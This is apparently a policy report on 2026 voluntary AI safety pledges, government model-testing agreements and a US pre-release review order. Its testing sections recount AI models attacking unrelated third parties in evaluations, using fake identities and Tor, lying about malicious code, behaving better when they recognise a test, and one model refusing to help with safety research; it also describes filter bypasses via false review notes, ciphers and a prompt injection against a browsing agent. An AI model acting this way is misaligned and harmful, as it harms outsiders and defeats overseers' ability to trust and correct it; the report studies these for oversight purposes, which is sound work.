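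Companies may also sign to win trust. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the September agreement as a way to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. A company with that motive might sign even when p is close to zero, but it would gain most from promises the public notices and least from those that outsiders can't check.

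### Three pledges compared

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first major set of safety pledges at the White House on 21 July 2023. The pledges applied only to future models more powerful than those already available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework that defines the level of risk it would find intolerable and explains how it would keep its models below that level.

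Trump and six company heads signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term for AI that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour before release | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment during training and deployment |
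| When to stop | No rule | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the company's own threshold | No rule, but companies must fix the problems they find |
| Outside checks | Outside testers, and rewards for people who report flaws | Outside testers, incentives to report flaws, and an account of how outsiders help assess risks, "if at all" | An independent auditor or evaluator |
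| Internal responsibility | Little detail | Assign roles and resources | A checking team and a committee of independent directors |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect unreleased model weights | Stop models from hacking other systems |
| Publication | Report each model's capabilities and limits | The same, and publish a framework by February 2025, with exceptions for sensitive details | No duty to publish findings |
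| Sharing information | With governments and other companies | More detail for trusted bodies, including home governments | Regular meetings of the companies to set standards |
| Labelling AI-made content | Yes, for audio and images | Yes, for audio and images | No |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

Only the Seoul text includes a promise to hold a model back, but each company sets its own threshold for doing so. The Joint Commitment has more detailed provisions on who checks a company's work, but it provides for less public disclosure, which makes it harder to find out whether those checks take place.

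The group of signatories also narrowed. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 and in Seoul but not in September 2026. Seoul's signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, while the Joint Commitment covers only American companies. One of them, Nvidia, is best known for selling the chips the others use to train their models.

### The Joint Commitment in detail

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) carries a news agency report that quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

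1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, including those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological or chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** Staff with the authority to do so confirm that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the controls work as intended.
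4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

This design resembles how banks and listed companies check their accounts, and each part addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A checking team that could take such warnings directly to independent directors might have made them harder to ignore.

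Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They also agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and said they would carry them out either way.

Trump's phrase "morally binding" has no legal meaning. A company that breaks the pledge faces embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House. The FTC might also treat a false claim to customers as deception. When reporters asked how the government would respond to misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, as Duball points out. He did not mention the FTC. The three agencies he named pursue crimes and foreign threats rather than lapses in a company's safety controls.

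Trump also said that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, but TechSpot notes that he never said who would sit on it. He may have meant a new national body, which could compare companies, or the directors' committees in the text, each of which answers to one company's shareholders.

The biggest gap is in the rules for evaluators. Companies apparently choose their own and do not have to publish the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the text does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls, agree to test only some of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter standards, but the text does leave these points undefined. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications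 regulator, complains more broadly that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the pledge a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited the president, Basu reports.

The clearest follow-up by early December came from one company acting alone. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. None of the four layers requires either step. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would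 postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which suggests that one developer can achieve little if its rivals carry on.

### Did companies keep the earlier promises?

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues assessed how well companies had kept the 2023 pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and gave each of the sixteen signatories credit for what its public documents showed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

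Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The scores measure disclosure, though, so a company could protect its weights well and still score low because it says little about how. A high score doesn't guarantee good conduct either. OpenAI came first in the study, and a year later two of its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The study wasn't designed to predict such failures, but its results show that outsiders can infer little from published documents. The paper recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

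The Seoul promises are easier to track because they committed companies to publishing a frontier safety policy by February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its 2025 reviews that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. xAI produced only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and published one in August.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it when a rival is ahead. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI is open about competitive pressure in this clause, but the clause weakens the company's promise when the public would most need it.

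In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on a model, and no body had authority to settle the dispute.

### What happened in the chemical industry

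Responsible Care is probably the best-studied safety pledge in any dangerous industry. The main American chemical trade association adopted the programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept its codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In its early years the programme had no outside verification and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

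Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Using emissions data from 1987 to 1996, they compared members' facilities with those of other chemical companies, adjusting for size and products. Members tended to be dirtier than others in their sectors when they joined. Afterwards they improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, a scheme can attract companies that want the reputation without the effort.

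Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that member plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. But they also found fewer accidents at member plants. One possible explanation is that an accident destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

If that explanation is right, AI pledges should work best where a failure hurts the developer. An agent that escapes and breaks into another company's network brings lawsuits and bad publicity, so a developer has its own reasons to prevent this. The developer has a weaker incentive to slow down research that adds to a risk everyone shares.

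The comparison has limits. Responsible Care covered well over a hundred companies, many of them unknown to the public, whereas journalists closely watch the six that signed in September 2026. King and Lenox could also use the toxic release reports that a 1986 law required from American plants each year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. Nobody could repeat the study on frontier developers, because no comparable record of their safety failures exists.

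### When the company picks its auditor

The best evidence on outside audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues suspected that auditors understated pollution to keep their clients, and tested this in an experiment with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

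Half of the plants continued as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate technicians repeated the pollution measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (smoke and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

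The finding on incentives applies well to the Joint Commitment, which lets developers choose their evaluators, as the Gujarat plants did. Evaluators who want repeat business have the same reason to be lenient. A central fund could pay them instead, and the companies could set one up through the meetings they have agreed to hold.

The rest of the Gujarat remedy would be harder to copy. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent measurement of a model's safety. Krywko also observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the methods for evaluating AI systems are falling behind the systems themselves. Honest audits in Gujarat probably led to cleaner factories because the auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant, whereas the auditor under the Joint Commitment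 reports to the company's own directors.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment shows what an outsider can learn from inside a developer, although the audits called for in the Joint Commitment would examine whether safety controls work.

After Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which suggests that METR was not just trying to please the company. Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress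 in its safety policy, although it based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed.

However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, since publishing methods for faster AI research would add to the danger the assessment was meant to measure. But the redactions also protect commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR needs Anthropic's consent to do another assessment.

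The auditors in Gujarat were paid by the companies they audited, whereas METR said in 2025 that it did not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Its assessment is therefore better evidence of what a willing developer and a fairly independent evaluator can do than of what a typical audit under the Joint Commitment will look like. A government body could reduce the redaction problem by reading the full version in confidence and stating publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

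### What supporters say

Supporters of pledges point first to speed. Six companies accepted the four layers within about two months of the summer's disclosures. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models began more than four years later. The Joint Commitment also covers agents that hack their way out of tests, which a rule drafted in 2021 could not have mentioned. But signing a promise is much quicker than carrying it out, and none of the four layers has a deadline.

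They also argue that a pledge sets shared norms. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* welcomed the 2023 promises to test for dangerous capabilities and share information about risks, and argued that companies could take steps towards public accountability while remaining competitive. Once rivals have made the same promise, a safety team can ask for money without seeming to put its employer at a disadvantage. Employees and journalists can also judge the company against its pledge, as the British parliamentarians did with Google.

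Some supporters would like self-regulation to last. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the September document a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but concedes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, hoped in 2023 that voluntary promises would prepare the way for binding ones.

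This second hope has partly come true. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became a model for the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, both of which call for the largest developers to write and follow one. Legislators could borrow the idea because it was specific and a dozen companies had already shown they could do it. They could adopt the requirement for outside audits in the same way, but someone would first have to decide who counts as an independent auditor.

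## Agreements that give government testers access to models

Officials can test a model themselves instead of relying on an auditor picked by the company, but they need the company's permission. An access agreement sets the terms. The two main government testers are CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and neither can block a release.

### What an agreement contains

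Outsiders know the terms mostly from announcements and published tests. The most basic terms are which models the testers will see and how early. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, said in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the US agreements cover testing both before and after a model's public release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

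NIST did not announce a minimum period for the tests. A team can run an existing set of questions in a few days, but it may need weeks to build a new test of how an agent behaves over a long task. The June 2026 executive order asks companies for 30 days of access to the models it covers.

The kind of access matters as much as the timing. Testers who use the ordinary customer interface learn how well the product's filters work. They need a version without filters to learn what the model could do for someone who got around them. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking, because it is "a trusted testing partner", according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

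Testers may also see a model's full written reasoning, which companies often show customers only in summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of all the Anthropic and OpenAI models they studied at UK AISI for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They lacked detailed information about how the companies had trained those models, which they say limited how well they could explain their findings.

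Confidentiality terms determine who sees the results. In the United States, experts from across the government can take part in evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking methods in their questions. For one investigation, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones.

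A company can also end its agreement, and NIST mentioned no penalty in its announcement for a developer that does so or withholds its next model. The government can change the terms too, and the Trump administration has already renegotiated the agreements it inherited.

### How the agreements came about

Britain was the first country to seek access to models for testing, but it had trouble getting it. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and leading developers backed the idea of testing models before release. The following April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. Anthropic then gave the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching the model in June 2024.

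In August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. Late that year, the US and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five. Meta was not among them.

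Six days later, the Commerce Department's announcement had disappeared from its website. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general site. Deleting the page does not cancel the agreements, but it removed one of the few public descriptions of what the companies had agreed to, leaving outsiders with even less to hold either side to.

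UK AISI works with each company under a separate understanding. In December 2025, for example, Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas with it for safety research. No British law requires any of these companies to continue.

### One evaluation, step by step

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. Models doing hacking exercises had recently attacked real outsiders, and the institute wanted to know whether Astra would do the same.

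The testers first obtained the model with its cyber classifiers turned off. These filters are meant to stop cyberattacks, so leaving them on would have hidden what the model attempted.

They then needed situations in which the model could misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an evaluation with 100 scenarios, which UK AISI produced with an automated pipeline. In each one, the model gets a hacking challenge with a specified target. It starts from a summary of earlier failed attempts, much as it would in a real long task, where a model has to condense its past work to fit within its memory. The model can also reach a third party unrelated to the challenge, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

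A tool called Petri uses other language models to simulate everything outside the model being tested, which has no access to the real internet. When the tested model sends a command, such as a request to open an account, Petri generates a realistic reply.

The testers score the model on how far it goes. Looking into a third party's software harms nobody, but creating a fake identity already breaks the limits of the exercise. The last stage is trying to deliver malicious code to the third party. The testers also check the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the simulation, because that affects how to interpret the score.

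GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In 89% of runs, Astra also wrote that the replies to its commands were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The attacks broke its instructions whether or not the replies were real.

Finally, the testers report their findings and the company decides what to do. OpenAI published its safety documentation for Astra on 3 September 2026. UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September. OpenAI was more favourable in its own safety overview, writing that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be right, since they come from different tests. But a better average is not very reassuring if the model does worse on the specific behaviour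 that had already affected real people.

### Faults that companies fixed

The clearest success involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI staff early access so they could learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws and combined them with text that hijacks any agent that reads it. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

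In the same year, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by trying to get past them. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models without these safeguards. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, its enforcement policies and the training of its filters.

Anthropic let both institutes attack its filters too. The testers got harmful requests through by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed them, or by writing them in a cipher. They also found a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on many different harmful requests. Anthropic patched the first weaknesses but redesigned part of its system in response to the jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that version.

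These accounts come mostly from the companies, which choose what to report. But the fixes were specific, and outsiders found problems that the companies' staff had missed.

Some evaluations don't find anything for the developer to fix. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest models it had tested on hacking, and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. This kind of result is more useful to people who defend networks than to the developer.

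### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut for the 95% upper bound the rule of three.

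| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, or zero. But after a thousand trials without a failure, testers still can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that would fail thousands of times a day in a popular product. They would need about three million such trials to lower the bound to one in a million, and a single trial of a long hacking task can take hours.

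The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but an attacker will look for the requests most likely to work rather than pick them at random. Repeated runs of the same scenario are also not fully independent, so 1,000 runs of 100 scenarios may provide much less evidence than 1,000 different scenarios.

UK AISI's results for eight models show how this works in practice.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it stopped short |
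|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5.1's score of 0.3% implies around 300 runs or more. Opus 5.5 scored zero, but if it also had 300 runs, its true rate could be as high as 1%, the rate measured for Opus 5. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but it stopped mostly because the attack looked too difficult. Its score may reflect a lack of skill and would be a poor guide to how a more capable successor will behave.

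More trials won't help if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would respect its limits, in just 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so much more often and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) contrasts two explanations for this improvement, and the data fit both. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they knew they were being watched.

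Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, since it may attack more readily if it thinks its victims are imaginary. Testers therefore have to work out what the model believed about its situation. Their best evidence is the reasoning it wrote down, which may not be accurate.

AISI says that testing whether a model will misbehave is much harder than testing what it can do. It placed a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in a simulation of work inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of the model sabotaging safety research, but the model often refused to help with that research. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

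### The July 2026 test that reached real people

In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Models had to find a protected piece of data on the network. The institute did 122 runs across seven models, 43 of them with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

The testers deliberately left the internet open so that models could download tools, and they switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. They did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Some tasks were also faulty. According to XenoSpectrum, the instructions in some runs prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs.

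In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there that was unrelated to the exercise. It used Tor, an anonymity network, to get past GitHub's checks, opened an account and submitted a malicious change to the project's code. It then used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the change.

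An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved it. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. They counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no resulting real-world harm and published its report on 4 August.

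UK AISI had given the models the internet connection, so they had not escaped from anything. The institute accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's first response also drew attention to the testing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely.

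In October both bodies published longer investigations that put more of the responsibility on the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

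Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the game. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real and unrelated person, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

When researchers added about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with sixteen pieces of evidence. After they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A model with a true failure rate of 12% would have no failures in 25 runs about 4% of the time, so a small test could have missed these attacks.

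The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and they found no clearly bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect.

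The faulty set-up explains how Mythos 5 could reach real people better than it explains why the model attacked them. UK AISI notes that in some runs the model did this even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

### Risks that testers create

Testers need capable models, few filters, realistic surroundings and hard tasks, and each of these makes an accident more likely or more serious. An access agreement can give government testers a more dangerous version of a model than any customer can buy, and the people an accident could harm have not agreed to the risk. In July, a cautious volunteer protected the public better than any technical barrier did.

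UK AISI admits it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic traced four incidents to evaluations built by one partner. The partner had told Claude it had no internet access, then accidentally connected it.

UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time. It is also adding live monitoring and checking that the intended solution works. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is to review the incident independently.

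These changes are sensible, but a sealed test, though safer, is also easier for a model to recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it identified the simulation too often to give trustworthy results. As models improve, testers may have to choose between reliable evidence and test conditions safe enough to justify. Future agreements could at least set containment standards for testers and specify who must warn outsiders when something goes wrong, as UK AISI warned GitHub.

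### Does it matter that testers cannot stop a release?

The main objection to access agreements is that testers depend on the company's goodwill. The company decides which version they test and for how long, and it can release the model regardless of what they find. Britain's early difficulties show that a general promise of access may achieve little. Testers who want future access also have a reason to soften their criticism.

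That last worry has not come true at UK AISI, which published embarrassing findings about both GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. Anthropic kept working closely with it. CAISI is harder to judge because, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has stopped publishing its research.

Supporters reply that cooperation helps testers find faults and companies fix them. The ChatGPT Agent case is good evidence for this. CAISI understood the system because OpenAI had explained it, and a hostile inspection might have taken much longer to find the same flaws. A company can also act on a private report the same day, without conceding anything to a regulator.

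The reply is convincing for security flaws and weak filters, which are easy to fix and which the company wants fixed as much as the government does. It is much less convincing when the only adequate response is to delay a valuable model. None of the fixes described above required a company to give up a release. Astra's tendency to attack outsiders is a harder problem because nobody can patch it in a day, and UK AISI could only report it.

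Testers would have more influence if they passed serious findings to a regulator that could act on them. But companies might then show testers less, and under a voluntary agreement officials could not force them to share more. The EU AI Office, at least in law, can fine a provider that refuses access.

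## The US 30-day review of models before release

The testing agreements largely let each company decide when government testers would see a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was more specific about timing. If a model is unusually good at hacking, its developer can choose whether to give American agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected outsiders.

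### What the order sets up

In the text printed in the Federal Register, Trump gives three bodies 60 days to design the review. They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian ones. The review has four steps:

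1. **Benchmark.** Officials measure how well a model can hack, using a classified set of tests, and fix a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation.** The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting CISA, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. Developers can ask about a model that is still under development.
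3. **Access.** The developer lets the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect its trade secrets.
4. **Choice of partners.** The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The last step is the reason for much of the design, because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first. Officials want banks, utilities and software makers to fix their own systems before criminals have a similar tool. Trump also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models, and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs.

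The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be following the text. The period ends when the developer releases the model to the partners, which may be well before the public release. For example, if a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 July and to the public on 1 September, the full 30 days would give the government access on 1 June, three months before the public.

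In the order, Trump ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under a standard clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't use it to challenge a designation it thinks is mistaken. The developer can still withdraw from the review.

### From 90 days to 30

The order grew out of officials' alarm about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected organisations because it was good at finding software flaws. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then Federal Reserve chair, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. By early May the White House was considering an order on vetting all new models. According to Axios' *New frontier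 of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see models before release but not to block them. Trump eventually chose something close to that.

Officials also argued about who should do the vetting. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job themselves. The agencies had a decent argument, because CAISI's experts may lack the classified information they would need. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that earlier tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies. The government now felt ready to test a model without the companies' help.

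Companies received a seven-page draft of the order in the week of the planned signing. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) describes it clause by clause. The draft already included the classified benchmark, the NSA director's role and the clause against licensing, but it gave the government up to 90 days with a model.

Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already travelling to it. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I really thought that could have been a blocker." Kahn attributes the change of mind to calls from David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, and from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly feared that the voluntary review would work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration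 could easily make it compulsory.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft. Anthropic was already holding Mythos back, so a review would have made little difference to it but might have slowed its rivals, including the companies run by Musk and Zuckerberg. Commercial interest probably explains some of the support and opposition, but Sacks had made the same kind of argument against AI regulation in general.

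Trump's base was split too. More than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute found that 79% favoured testing before release and 87% favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for regulation, and the second question may have drawn more support because it described the models as a threat. Even so, most Republicans clearly did not share Sacks's position.

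Trump signed the order twelve days later without a ceremony. The most obvious change from the draft, as PPC Land had described it, was that the review window fell from 90 days to 30. This addressed the complaint about delay but did little to address Sacks's fear of a disguised licence, which applies to a review of either length. The White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned clients that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most companies join, and that companies that stay out may then face informal pressure.

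The shorter window matters to developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and published its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. To give the government 90 days with Astra before that publication, OpenAI would have had to hand the model over by 5 June, about five weeks before it released GPT-5.6. With a 30-day window, it could have waited until 4 August.

### A framework the public cannot read

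The order is only an outline. Officials put the working rules in a separate framework, which they finished by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August the White House went over the framework with those three, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some others. Forlini says various smaller companies attended the meeting, but a source told Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*) that only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

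The White House then declined to publish the framework. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it does not require anyone to release the framework. An official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" material merely because it was unclassified. Defenders of the decision have also cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal.

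Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the August meeting or talked to those who did. The table compares their accounts with the two earlier documents.

| Feature | Draft, May 2026 | Order, 2 June 2026 | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Models covered | Above a classified hacking threshold | The same | Closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk |
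| Condition of the model | Under development when a developer first asks | The same | As close to launch-ready as possible |
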